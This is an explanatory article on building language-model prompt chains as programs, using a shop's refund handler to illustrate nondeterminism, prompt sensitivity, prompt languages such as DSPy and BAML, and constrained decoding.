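# Prompts as programs: how chains of language-model calls are built, tested, verified and secured

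## What does it mean to say that a prompt is a program?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text, called a prompt, supplied by a person or another program. The prompt can be any text in ordinary language, such as an instruction, a question, or a document followed by a question. Many software developers now build these models into their products. The product's code assembles a prompt, sends it to the model and acts on the reply, so part of what the product does depends on English sentences instead of Python or Java statements. Several groups of researchers have concluded that these sentences are programs and that writing them is programming. How far that is true depends first on what a model does with a prompt.

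### From a prompt to a reply

Models read and write text in tokens, units that are a word or part of a word. Wu, Yang and Murali (2026), in *Imprompt*, give a compact formal account of the process. For any sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and feeds the longer sequence back in. The loop ends when the draw produces a special token that marks the end. For a prompt s, the probability of one particular reply t₁ … tₖ is therefore a product:

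P(t₁ … tₖ | s) = P(t₁ | s) × P(t₂ | s, t₁) × … × P(tₖ | s, t₁ … tₖ₋₁)

If the three tokens of a reply have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the model produces that reply about 68 times in 100. A setting called the temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. The prompt, model and settings together determine how likely each possible output is.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, offered an explanation of why continuing a text can amount to carrying out an instruction. OpenAI's early large model GPT-3 had learned to predict the next token in text that people had written, so a prompt works when the wanted answer is a likely continuation of it. They tested this on translation from French. A bare prompt (the word "French", a colon and the phrase, then "English" and a colon) with no worked examples scored 33.3 on BLEU, a measure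 of overlap with reference translations. OpenAI's own format, which they reran on the same model, scored 18.7 without examples and 27.9 with ten. They took this to mean that examples in a prompt mostly point the model to a task it has already learned. One translation task is weak evidence for a general claim, but it gives a first sense in which prompting resembles programming, since the prompt writer calls an existing function without writing its body. Developers have since trained models specifically to follow instructions, which makes the call more direct.

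### A refund handler in five calls

An online shop might use a language model to handle customers' complaints. For each refund request, its program makes five model calls, each consisting of one request to the model and the model's reply. The first call classifies the message, the second extracts the order number and the amount, the third checks the refund request against the refund policy, the fourth chooses an action, and the fifth writes the answer to the customer.

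For each call the shop's developer has written a prompt template: fixed text with slots that the program fills at run time. The template for the third call might look like this, with the slots in braces:

```
You check refund requests for an online shop.

Refund policy: {policy}
Order record: {order_record}
Customer's message: {message}

Decide whether the policy allows a refund of {amount}.
Reply only with JSON containing two fields:
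  "eligible": true or false
  "reason": one sentence naming the rule that applies
```

JSON is a plain-text format for named fields, which ordinary code can read easily. The shop's template is typical. In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) analysed 2,163 templates from open-source applications and found an instruction or question in 87% of them, background material in 56% and a description of the output format in 40%. About half had a slot for the main material the model was to work on. Developers often gave their slots names like "text" or "input", which are as unhelpful to the next reader as a variable called "x". Small changes in wording also mattered. In a test on 15 filled-in templates, adding one sentence that forbade any text besides the JSON raised the share of replies that code could read directly from 40% to 100% with Llama 3, and from 87% to 100% with GPT-4o.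 Both models are now old and the sample was small, but the result explains why the shop's template includes the word "only".

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid, gives the order number 48213, and asks for the 39 euros back. The program puts the message into the first template and gets back the label "refund request". If the label had been "technical question", the code would have sent the message elsewhere. The second call returns the order number and the amount as two fields. Ordinary code, with no model involved, then looks up order 48213 in the shop's database and finds a kettle at 39 euros, delivered 12 days ago. The program puts that record into the third template along with the message, the amount and the policy, which allows the return of unused goods within 30 days and provides a full refund for goods that arrive damaged. The third call returns the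 judgement that the customer is eligible because the goods arrived damaged. The fourth prompt contains this judgement and a list of permitted actions: pay the refund, request a photograph, refuse, or pass the case to an employee. The model selects the payment, and the program runs its payment function. A function that a model can have the program run in this way is called a tool. The fifth call receives the message and the action taken, and produces a short apology that says the 39 euros are on their way.

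This is a chain, a program in which the output of one model call becomes input to another. The developer fixed the order of the steps, and in step four the model chooses from a list. The program would be an agent if the shop had instead given the model the same tools (look up an order, read the policy, pay, send mail) and let it decide what to do after each result until it judged the case closed. *Building effective agents*, a guide that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2024, separates the two by who directs the process. Predefined code directs a "workflow", whereas in an agent the model directs the process, usually by calling tools in a loop. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones where nobody can list the steps beforehand, and warns that agents cost more and can compound their errors. Usage varies, and Simon Willison complained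 in a note on the guide that most people who say "agent" assume everyone shares their definition.

### Which prompts count

In *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the definition that later work most directly builds on. They start from an older definition of a program as a collection of specifications that may take variable inputs and that a computing device can execute or interpret. They then define a prompt program as a prompt that accepts variable inputs, that a model can interpret to act or generate output, and that runs inside a software application or other code. Their example is a video-conferencing feature that takes a meeting transcript and a participant's name and returns that person's tasks and deadlines.

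The definition leaves out most of what people do with chatbots. A developer who asks ChatGPT about one particular error message has written a prompt but not a program, because the prompt takes no inputs, covers no other case and belongs to no application. The same is true of a shop employee who pastes one complaint into a chat window and asks whether the policy covers it. If the same question, even in the same words, is put into a template that runs on every complaint, it becomes a prompt program. *Prompts are Programs* (Guy, de Halleux and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that a chat session leaves nothing that anyone could reuse, share or parameterise. It also separates the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer writes for an application, from the user prompt, which a person then types in. Under the definition, a chatbot's system prompt is therefore a program that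 takes the user's words as input.

This standard is broad because it requires only that the text take inputs and that a machine run it. The machine need not run it the same way each time. One could object that a letter of instructions to a clerk would also count as a program if the clerk were a machine. Calling a prompt a program is useful only if programmers' methods also work for prompts, and some do.

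Prompts can be composed like code. The second call's output feeds the third much as one function's return value feeds another, and developers split long prompts by responsibility, as they do with code. Prompts can also be reused. The judging template would work for exchanges too, with a different policy in the slot. And like code, prompts need maintenance. When the shop shortens its return period to 14 days, somebody has to find every template that repeats the old rule.

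Unlike conventional code, a prompt has no fixed meaning. An "if" in Python has a definition that holds on every machine. Wu and colleagues point out in *Imprompt* that there is no fixed set of instructions beneath a prompt, so the meaning of a program in a prompt language depends on how a compiler turns it into model calls. They wrote a small branching procedure for deciding whether a use of copyrighted material is fair, and defined two ways to run such procedures. One sends the whole procedure as a single prompt, so the branches are only text for the model to read. The other sends it step by step, while ordinary code keeps track of the current step and takes the branch. If the shop's template says to stop when the message is not about a refund, the model will probably comply. If code between the first and second calls checks the label, the program always stops when the label is anything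 else, although the label itself may be wrong.

A prompt does have an exact meaning for a given model and its settings. By the formula above, that meaning is the distribution over replies. But nobody can work out the distribution by reading the prompt, and it changes when the same prompt is run on a new model. Even developers who had written dozens of prompts told Liang and colleagues that they could not reliably predict what a model would do with them.

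A prompt can also be ambiguous. Suppose the shop's policy allows returns "within 30 days", and a customer wants to return an unused kettle that was ordered 33 days ago and received 28 days ago. A programmer writing this rule in code would have had to choose which date to count from, and would have noticed the ambiguity. The prompt runs without an error, and the model accepts or rejects the return, possibly not the same way each time. There also isn't always a second text to check the answer against. Ordinary projects keep the requirements in one document and the code in another, but Liang and colleagues observe that in a prompt the same sentences serve as both.

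### From Dijkstra's objection to "programmatic prompting"

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) expected trouble of this sort in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. People had proposed machines that would take instructions in their users' native languages, expecting the machines to take on more of the work. Dijkstra replied that the choice of interface affects the total amount of work as well as its division, because communicating across the interface is work too. A badly chosen interface can add work on both sides. He cited the history of mathematics, which he said stalled while it remained verbal and advanced rapidly with the symbolism of Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz. Formal texts have to obey only a few simple rules, and those rules exclude a great deal of nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. Dijkstra guessed that if computers had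 accepted only native languages from the start, computer science would have consisted mainly of the struggle to get from there to a well-defined formal system.

Dijkstra also suspected that such machines would be as hard to build as to use. They now exist and are easy to use for casual purposes, but his objection has held up better for building software. The effort to put formal structure around prompts, through languages such as LMQL and DSPy, looks rather like the struggle he imagined.

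*Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026) argues that natural language should not fully replace formal languages, and supports part of the argument by comparing the lengths of descriptions in each. Let H be the information, in bits, in the exact output that a user has in mind, and σ the part of it that the result must match to be acceptable. σ is low for "Write a poem" and reaches its maximum, H, when the user wants one specific image reproduced. A description in natural language needs at least σ + Δ bits, where Δ is the overhead of using a general-purpose language for a specialized subject. A formal description specifies the whole output even if the user needs only part of it to match, so it takes H + R bits, where R is the formal language's redundancy. The natural-language description must therefore be longer when σ exceeds H + R − Δ. Since σ cannot exceed H, this can happen only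 if the formal language's redundancy R is smaller than Δ.

The result is about the length of descriptions and assumes that shorter is better, so it does not show which kind people get right more often. It is still a sensible guide to which parts of the refund handler should be prompts and which should be code. The apology can be worded in many acceptable ways, and a prompt is the easy way to ask for one. A rule that refunds above 200 euros need a manager's approval belongs in code because it has only one correct reading.

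Programming in natural language became practical with GPT-3. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) described prompting as this kind of programming, and noted that natural language is far more complex than a programming language and not deterministic. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) introduced chaining to work around the weaknesses of a single call. In its example, a model had to rewrite blunt feedback about a talk with three faults as friendly advice. A single call produced a vague paragraph. A chain of three calls split the feedback into problems, suggested remedies for each and then composed the text, which covered all three faults. In a study with 20 participants, people got the better result with the chain about 82% of the time, using the same model. However, they could inspect and edit what passed between the steps. Nobody does this when the shop's handler runs, so the figure does not apply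 to it.

By 2024 such constructions were known as compound AI systems. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, credit Zaharia and colleagues with defining these as systems that tackle AI tasks with several interacting components. Lee and colleagues draw such a system as a graph in which each node performs an operation and each connection can switch on or off depending on what has happened so far. In the refund handler, for example, the connection from the first call to the second is active only for refund requests. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) describes a typical node, which combines its inputs using a template, gets a model's response and passes it on. Lee and colleagues also list the prompt among a node's adjustable parameters, next to numerical ones such as the temperature, so the program's text is tuned against a score, which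 is unusual for source code.

The most recent proposal, Dingler's *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026), distinguishes two ways that people work with prompts. It reserves "prompt engineering" for the skill of getting a good answer out of a model while a person reads each output and tries again. "Programmatic prompting" is the engineering discipline for prompts that must work without a person checking each output. In Dingler's example, a prompt asks the model to summarise a support ticket concisely and without apologising. The engineered version keeps nearly the same words and adds a version number, an owner, defined input and output formats, 114 stored test tickets, and a contract that states what must be true of the reply. In this case, the contract requires the severity rating to agree with a written rubric in at least 97% of the test cases. Dingler calls the liability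 that builds up without these additions "prompt debt".

Dingler insists that this is a difference in kind, arguing that without a stored specification, a "regression" (a case that used to work and now fails) is undefined rather than just badly measured. The argument is persuasive about regressions. It is less clear that it divides all practice in two, and Dingler concedes that many people who call their work prompt engineering already keep templates under version control and run test suites. Liang and colleagues also draw the line elsewhere. Under their definition, the shop's five templates are programs from the first day the code runs them, whereas under Dingler's, a developer who has only tried each template on a handful of messages and liked the answers has not yet begun to engineer them.

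## Why is the behaviour of a prompt hard to predict?

If the shop's developer tries the eligibility template on ten old complaints and gets ten sensible judgements, that is weak evidence of how the template will judge an eleventh. It might not even give the same ten judgements tomorrow. The software picks each token partly by chance, which is easy to switch off, but two other causes of variation are harder to remove. The computers that run the model can shift the token probabilities slightly between two runs of the same prompt, and a small edit to the prompt's wording or layout can shift them a lot, in a direction that is hard to predict.

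### Chance in the choice of tokens

At each step a model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature stretches the differences between scores, so the leading token takes more of the probability. A high temperature shrinks them. Suppose that, at the point where the refund handler's model names an action, only three tokens have scores high enough to matter: "pay" with 2, "photo" with 1 and "refuse" with 0.

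| Temperature | pay | photo | refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

At temperature 1, a customer who sent the same complaint repeatedly would get the money about two times in three and a refusal about one time in eleven. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score instead.

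This variation might change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it matters more when code acts on the reply. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe a customer-support agent that, given the same message, may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the customer's account in another, and recommend passing the case to a human in a third. They also point out that the draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, the seed. Anyone who fixes the seed, the model, the full prompt, the settings and the arithmetic can therefore repeat a sampled reply exactly. But fixing the seed doesn't prevent differences caused by an order record that changed between runs, and fixing the arithmetic is difficult.

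### Different replies at temperature zero

Developers often set the temperature to zero to get repeatable behaviour, but identical requests still sometimes get different replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives the clearest explanation.

The unpredictability starts with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. In a format that keeps three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 is rounded from 1253.4 to 1250. Because rounding happens after every addition, the order of the additions affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab shuffled one list of eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different sums.

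The scores vary because the server runs requests through the model in batches of different sizes. A common theory was that graphics processors (GPUs), which do many additions in parallel, finish them in an unpredictable order, but when the company ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was the same to the last bit every time. Each batch contains requests that arrived at about the same time. In a large batch, each processor core can add up one row of numbers alone. In a small batch that would leave cores idle, so the software splits a single long sum among several cores and then adds their partial results. This changes the order in which the numbers are added, and therefore how they are rounded. A complaint that reaches the server at three in the morning may get slightly different scores from the same complaint at noon, because the number of people using the model affects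 the batch size. A routine is batch-invariant if it adds up each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size.

These differences usually don't affect the output. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 replies were identical.

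A model can give different replies to the same prompt even when no other requests share the batch. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, sent one prompt repeatedly on its own to an Nvidia H100 processor, and the default routine for one part of the model produced differing replies. In one case a score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280, which reversed the order of two tokens. The replies became identical once they disabled that routine. They also found that two of 188 requests for a function call, about 1%, produced a different call when the other requests in the batch changed. In the refund handler, a different call could mean a payment instead of a refusal.

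Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured which token probabilities vary most between runs. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of processor, 50 times per configuration, and compared the token probabilities instead of the finished text. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The raw scores fluctuated by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities. With two candidate tokens, raising one token's score by 0.125 relative to the other's increases its probability from 0.5 to 0.53, but from 0.99 only to 0.991.

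At temperature zero, a shift like this changes the reply only if the top tokens are nearly tied. At higher temperatures, it slightly changes the odds of every draw where the token probabilities are in the middle range. Fu and colleagues suggest that developers could therefore estimate how exposed a reply is to these shifts from the token probabilities of a single run. For a kettle with a cracked lid, the token "true" after "eligible" might have a probability of 0.99. For the unused kettle, whose place inside or outside the 30 days depends on the date the model counts from, the probability might be close to 0.5, and the outcome could then depend on the server's load.

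### What repeatable replies cost

Batch-invariant routines are slower because they give up the fastest method for each batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each in its normal mode, 55 seconds with the company's first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved one. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that a single request that needs a repeatable reply slows every request in its batch. In its test, a server produced 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests, but 415 when one of the eleven needed a repeatable reply and all of them had to run in batch-invariant mode.

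Their own system lets the server generate tokens in the fast, unrepeatable way and checks them afterwards. Every few dozen tokens, the server replays the latest stretch in a batch of fixed shape, so that the additions always happen in the same order. It keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, discards the rest, takes the next token from the replay and continues from there. In the test with eleven requests, this gave 911 tokens per second. Mismatches were uncommon enough that the server had to recompute at most about 11% of the tokens in any of eight workloads, even when every request was checked this way.

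Qi and colleagues avoid the replay with BlockLock, which holds the batch size constant and pads prompts to a set width. The standard routines then add a request's numbers in the same order whatever the other requests contain. When they repeated requests ten times alongside different requests, ordinary batching gave the same reply in about 53% of the comparisons, and BlockLock did in all of them. The variant that serves the whole batch added less than 1% to the running time in one software framework and 5 to 7% in another, where batch-invariant routines more than doubled it. The padding can be wasteful, and on one realistic workload it added 44%. The guarantee also no longer holds if the batch size, hardware or software changes.

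Only whoever runs the servers can apply these remedies, so developers who use a provider's model have to accept whatever consistency the provider offers. OpenAI, for instance, lets developers set a seed but promises only "mostly consistent" replies. Providers also update the models themselves.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against removing the variation, because one canonical reply per prompt hides the model's distribution over replies. If the refund handler would approve a borderline claim in 60 draws out of 100, a developer who samples many replies learns that the case is uncertain, while one who always takes the top token sees only an approval. Taking a single reply can also hide dangerous replies that turn up once in a thousand draws. Some methods also depend on variation, such as sampling several answers to a problem and taking a vote. Joshi and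 colleagues would rather have stable outcome frequencies and stable meaning than bit-for-bit identical replies.

This is a good argument against judging a model by its top token alone, but a weaker one against repeatable arithmetic. Gond and colleagues built LLM-42 on serving software whose sampler always makes the same draw for the same input and seed. If the arithmetic is also repeatable, a developer could run the eligibility check with 100 different seeds to see how much the results vary, then rerun a bad case exactly. LLM-42 also lets a program request repeatability for individual requests, so the shop could ask for it when the model judges a claim but not when it writes the apology.

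A repeatable reply can still be wrong. If the model counts the 30 days from the order date when the shop meant the delivery date, a deterministic server will refuse the unused kettle every time. Replies that are stable under one wording can also change under another. In *When Stability Fails*, a 2026 study of scientific decision-making, models picked out important genes from the same data under two similar prompts. Each prompt could give highly stable lists over repeated runs, but the two prompts' lists differed. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, which may account for some of the difference.

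### Sensitivity to wording and format

Researchers knew about the effect of wording before the current generation of models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that changing only spacing, separators and capital letters could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some models. Another 2024 study found that the effects were smaller in more capable models but did not disappear.

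Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the effect of rewording prompts on a task that resembles the shop's eligibility check, in which models grade a text against a stated criterion, such as whether an answer is correct. They took existing grading prompts, had a model write four rewordings of each, and had people check that the meaning had not changed. They ran five models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Kimi-K2.5, on 12 datasets at a temperature close to zero, for a total of 825 combinations. They measured how well a model's grades agreed across the five wordings using Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

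Five runs of the same prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Across different wordings, kappa averaged 0.40 in the paper's results table, though its text gives 0.24. Both are well below 0.61, which the paper takes as the usual minimum for human studies. Agreement was best when the models checked whether an answer followed from given evidence (0.69) and poor when they graded open-ended replies (0.28). No wording was best in every case. Pairs of prompts closer in meaning, by an automatic measure, did not agree more.

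Differences in meaning between the prompts probably explain only part of the drop. The rewordings may have changed the task, since one prompt uses "understandable" and another "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a higher bar. Human raters put the equivalence of the prompts at only 76 out of 100. But ten annotators who graded texts under the same variants reached an agreement of 0.80 on a normalised scale. The age of the models is a bigger worry. Subasic and colleagues say that newer models have the same problem, but the figures they give, from a comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1, show how far the two models agree with each other, not how consistent GPT-5.1 is when the wording changes.

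*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 25 tasks from each of two agent benchmarks and on 12 altered versions of every task. The alterations removed information, added something irrelevant or inserted something false in the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions. Every model did worse on both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on the first and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the second. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 6% of its score on the first and 13% on the second. Two DeepSeek models of nearly equal general ability lost 4% and 47% on the first benchmark, so general ability is a poor guide to how much such alterations will lower a model's score.

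Most of these edits change much more than the wording, and it is unsurprising that a model fails when a necessary fact is removed. The irrelevant additions are better evidence of unpredictability because they leave the correct solution unchanged. Among the five models for which Xu and colleagues had detailed scores, these additions lowered scores on the first benchmark more than missing or false information did. A customer who tells a long story about a birthday party before mentioning the cracked lid adds the same kind of irrelevant text to the shop's prompt.

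Layout alone can also change a model's accuracy, and the effect differs by model. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) gave models the same electrical-grid problems in four formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was 0.257 with the best format and 0.789 with the worst. Claude Sonnet 4.5's error varied far less, and was lowest with a format that gave Gemini more than twice its own lowest error. A newer model can also handle a format worse than its predecessor. In *The Format Tax* (2026), software forced the models' output to be valid XML, a markup format. The small model gpt-5-nano scored 86.7% under this constraint, while its successor gpt-5.4-nano scored only 29.5%, although the successor had no such trouble with JSON.

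Part of the accuracy that models lose when the format changes is lost because code cannot parse their replies. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five ways of specifying the output format over 140,000 replies from four models, and found that accuracy depended strongly on whether code could parse the reply. Parsing failures are comparatively easy to fix because a program can detect them, but a well-formed "false" that should have been "true" is much harder to catch.

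Sometimes a prompt's wording hardly matters. *KairosAgent* (2026), which describes a forecasting system, rephrased the system's instructions for using tools and found that accuracy changed by at most 1.95 points in any of three subject areas. So a developer can't assume that a prompt is either fragile or robust, and has to test it on the task and model in question.

### What developers learn from experience

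Even people who write prompts for a living are not always confident that they understand how a model will behave. Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 developers about the most recent prompt program they had written. The developers all worked in much the same way: they ran the prompt, looked at the replies or scores, formed a belief about how the model behaved, and revised the text. Experienced programmers normally build a reliable mental picture of their code this way, but eleven of the 20 said they were not always confident in theirs. One said they had never been confident in predicting a model's behaviour, "and I don't think I ever will".

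The developers also disagreed with each other. Nine put worked examples into their prompts to get better results, while three avoided examples because they thought the model would copy them too closely. Six doubted that the published advice on prompting helped. Some of what worked would be hard to put in a manual. One developer wanted explanations of code that a sixth grader could follow, but found the model's explanations too long. The developer added to the prompt that sixth graders don't really like reading, and the explanations became shorter.

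The finding that even developers who had written dozens of prompts could not form reliable expectations is based on few people. The median participant had written ten prompt programs. Seven had written 20 or more, and four of those seven were among the eleven who voiced doubts. The developers were also using models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Liang and colleagues warn that their findings on sensitivity to prompts may not hold as models change. The later measurements suggest the difficulty persists, but nobody has repeated the interviews with developers who use the models of late 2026.

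## What do programming languages and compilers for prompts do?

For each of the refund handler's five calls, someone has to turn the order record into text for its slot in the prompt, write the instructions, decide whether the model should reason before it answers, convert the reply into values that code can use, and rewrite the prompt when the results are bad. Prompt languages and compilers automate parts of this work, and some even write the instructions.

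### From strings to signatures

The fourth call chooses an action. Written by hand in Python, it might look like this:

```python
prompt = f"""You handle refund requests for an online shop.

Judgement: eligible = {eligible}, because {reason}
Customer's message: {message}

Choose the next action. Reply with exactly one of these words
and nothing else: pay, photo, refuse, employee."""

reply = call_model(prompt)
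action = reply.strip().lower()
if action not in ("pay", "photo", "refuse", "employee"):
    raise ValueError(reply)
```

In DSPy, a Python framework whose name stands for "Declarative Self-improving Python", the developer writes a signature instead:

```python
class ChooseAction(dspy.Signature):
    """Choose the shop's next action on a refund request."""
    eligible: bool = dspy.InputField()
    reason: str = dspy.InputField(desc="the policy rule that applies")
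    message: str = dspy.InputField(desc="the customer's message")
    action: Literal["pay", "photo", "refuse", "employee"] = dspy.OutputField()

choose = dspy.Predict(ChooseAction)
```

The signature lists the inputs and outputs with their types and states the task in one sentence. DSPy builds the prompt from it and converts the reply into one of the four permitted values. If the developer replaces `Predict` with `ChainOfThought`, the model writes out reasoning before it names the action. Because the signature doesn't fix the prompt's full wording, DSPy can add worked examples or search for better instructions without changing the code around the call.

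LMQL focuses on constraining the text a model generates. Developers write these constraints in a mix of ordinary scripting and clauses in the style of the database language SQL, according to Wu and colleagues. The shop's developer could keep the hand-written prompt and require the answer to be one of the four actions. The software would then block any other answer during generation.

BAML, a language from the company Boundary, treats a prompt as the body of a typed function. The developer writes the prompt with a placeholder, which BAML replaces with a description of the output format generated from the function's return type. If the shop added a fifth action to the type, the description would change to match. BAML also generates Python, TypeScript or Ruby code so that the rest of the program can call the prompt like any other function. According to Boundary's documentation, a developer can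 move a function to another provider's model by changing one line, although the new model may behave differently.

In all of these languages, code normally copies values into a prompt and copies results out. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (Cheng, Weber and colleagues, 2025) presents Nightjar, a system that lets prompts and programs share state instead. A prompt sits inside a Python program like a statement, and it can read and assign the program's variables, change its objects in place and break out of a loop. The model does this by issuing requests, for example to look up a variable. Ordinary code called a handler carries out each request, then either returns control to the model or ends the prompt.

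One example program answers questions about a graph of paper citations and updates it on request. The hand-written version converts the graph to text, prompts the model to return the complete updated graph, and rebuilds it from the reply. With Nightjar, the model can edit just the entry that has to change. On six queries over a graph of 25 papers, the Nightjar program passed 83% of the time, compared with 33% for the hand-written one, but it took 77 seconds instead of 31. Across all tests, Nightjar programs were about 40% shorter than hand-written ones and at least comparable in accuracy, and took between 0.4 and 4.3 times as long to run.

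Letting a prompt assign any variable in scope may add risk as well as slow the program down. A bad reply to the hand-written fourth prompt can at worst name the wrong action out of four, but a bad reply to a prompt with this wider access could also change the amount of the refund.

Imprompt, from July 2026, separates the task from its execution more strictly than DSPy does. Wu and colleagues object that DSPy's users still have to choose between modules such as `Predict` and `ChainOfThought`, often by trial and error, and that the choice can change the results considerably. In Imprompt the developer writes the steps, branches and types, then picks a compiler that handles such details. A compiler may run a procedure as one prompt or step by step, and the choice of compiler also determines what the program means. Anything the compiled program can do therefore counts as acceptable behaviour of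 the original, so a compiler cannot be wrong in the way a Python compiler can. Developers have to compare compilers by how often the results are right.

Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee about the form of an Imprompt program's output. A type in Imprompt is a set of permitted strings, so `Bool` is the set of "true" and "false". The compiler that produces a single prompt uses the types to work out which outputs the whole program could print. It joins the sets for consecutive statements end to end, allows either branch's set for an "if", and allows any number of repetitions for a loop. If the software enforces the resulting constraint during generation, every output will satisfy it. The guarantee covers only form, so the type checker accepts a line that asks the model what day of the week it is and requires the answer to be true or false.

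### Enforcing the form of a reply

The software can make a reply fit a schema by restricting which tokens the model can generate, or by letting the model write freely and repairing the text afterwards.

The first method is constrained decoding. At each step, it finds the tokens that could continue a valid output and sets the probability of all others to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1. Suppose the third call has to answer "true" or "false", but without constraints the model would begin with "Not" (for "Not eligible") with probability 0.5, "true" with 0.3 and "false" with 0.2. Constrained decoding removes "Not" and divides the rest by 0.5, which gives "true" 0.6 and "false" 0.4. If the customer is not eligible, the chance of a correct answer in the required form rises from 0.2 to 0.4. However, a tolerant parser that read "Not eligible"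 as "false" would get the right answer from the unconstrained output with probability 0.7.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking cannot hurt under certain conditions. If the correct answer Y\* consists of T tokens, then its probability under the constraint is

P_C(Y\*) = P(Y\*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Every Z is at most 1, so the probability never falls. The proof assumes that the schema allows the correct answer and that the prompt, the required format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong form as an error, which is why masking looks harmless in the "Not eligible" example.

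Their experiments on eleven open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters agree with the proof. When both methods used the same prompt and format, constrained decoding matched or beat free generation. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from schemas that included a known fact about the answer, such as that it had exactly eight letters.

Earlier studies had found that structured output makes models less accurate, and *The Format Tax* traced most of the loss to the prompt. Across six open-weight models, asking for a structured reply lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, while the constraint on tokens lowered it by 1.6. Most of the recent closed models lost little or no accuracy. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) argues that the tests were too easy for such models, and reports a loss of 5.3 points for Claude Opus 4.7 on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition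 for school students.

Very small models can lose far more accuracy. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters 200 requests to schedule a meeting. Every reply fitted the schema, whether the software enforced it or the prompt only described it, but 91.5% of the replies were correct without enforcement and 48% with it. In one error, the model entered 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Nguyen and colleagues' proof shows that masking alone cannot cause such a drop if the schema permits the correct reply exactly as the model would have written it. The enforced version probably changed something else as well, such as the order or spacing of the fields.

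*The Format Tax*, Ray, and Nguyen and colleagues all find that it helps to let the model reason in ordinary text first and impose the format only on the final answer. The shop's third template does the opposite by asking for "eligible" before "reason", so a model without a separate reasoning stage gives its verdict before writing any reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues report that using a second call to convert free text into JSON nearly doubles the number of tokens, while switching to constrained decoding partway through a single reply added fewer than 15 tokens.

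How much constrained decoding slows a model varies widely. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), it made small models take 3.6 to 8.2 times as long on school mathematics problems. In Ray's scheduling test, the average time rose only from 1.63 to 1.69 seconds. Differences in software and schema complexity probably explain much of this variation.

BAML uses the second method, repair. Its parser looks for the smallest set of edits that makes the model's text fit the schema. It can add missing quotation marks, delete a trailing comma, remove extra text around the answer, or put a single value into a list where the schema requires one. It works with any provider's model because it doesn't need token probabilities. In *Prompting vs JSON Mode vs Function Calling vs Constrained Generation vs SAP*, Gupta tested it on 1,000 function-calling tasks per model. GPT-4o scored 93% with BAML's parser and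 87.4% with OpenAI's own function calling, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94.4% with BAML's parser and 78.1% with function calling. Gupta's *Beating OpenAI's structured outputs on cost, accuracy and speed* reports that BAML runs at two to four times the speed of OpenAI's strict mode. Gupta founded Boundary, which makes BAML, so these are a vendor's measurements of its own product, and the models date from 2024.

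Repairing a reply can produce the wrong result. When a reply contains several possible outputs, BAML picks the one that fits best. If the model wrote out both a payment and a refusal while assessing a claim, both would fit the schema, and the parser could pick the wrong one. A program can instead discard a malformed reply and make another call to the model.

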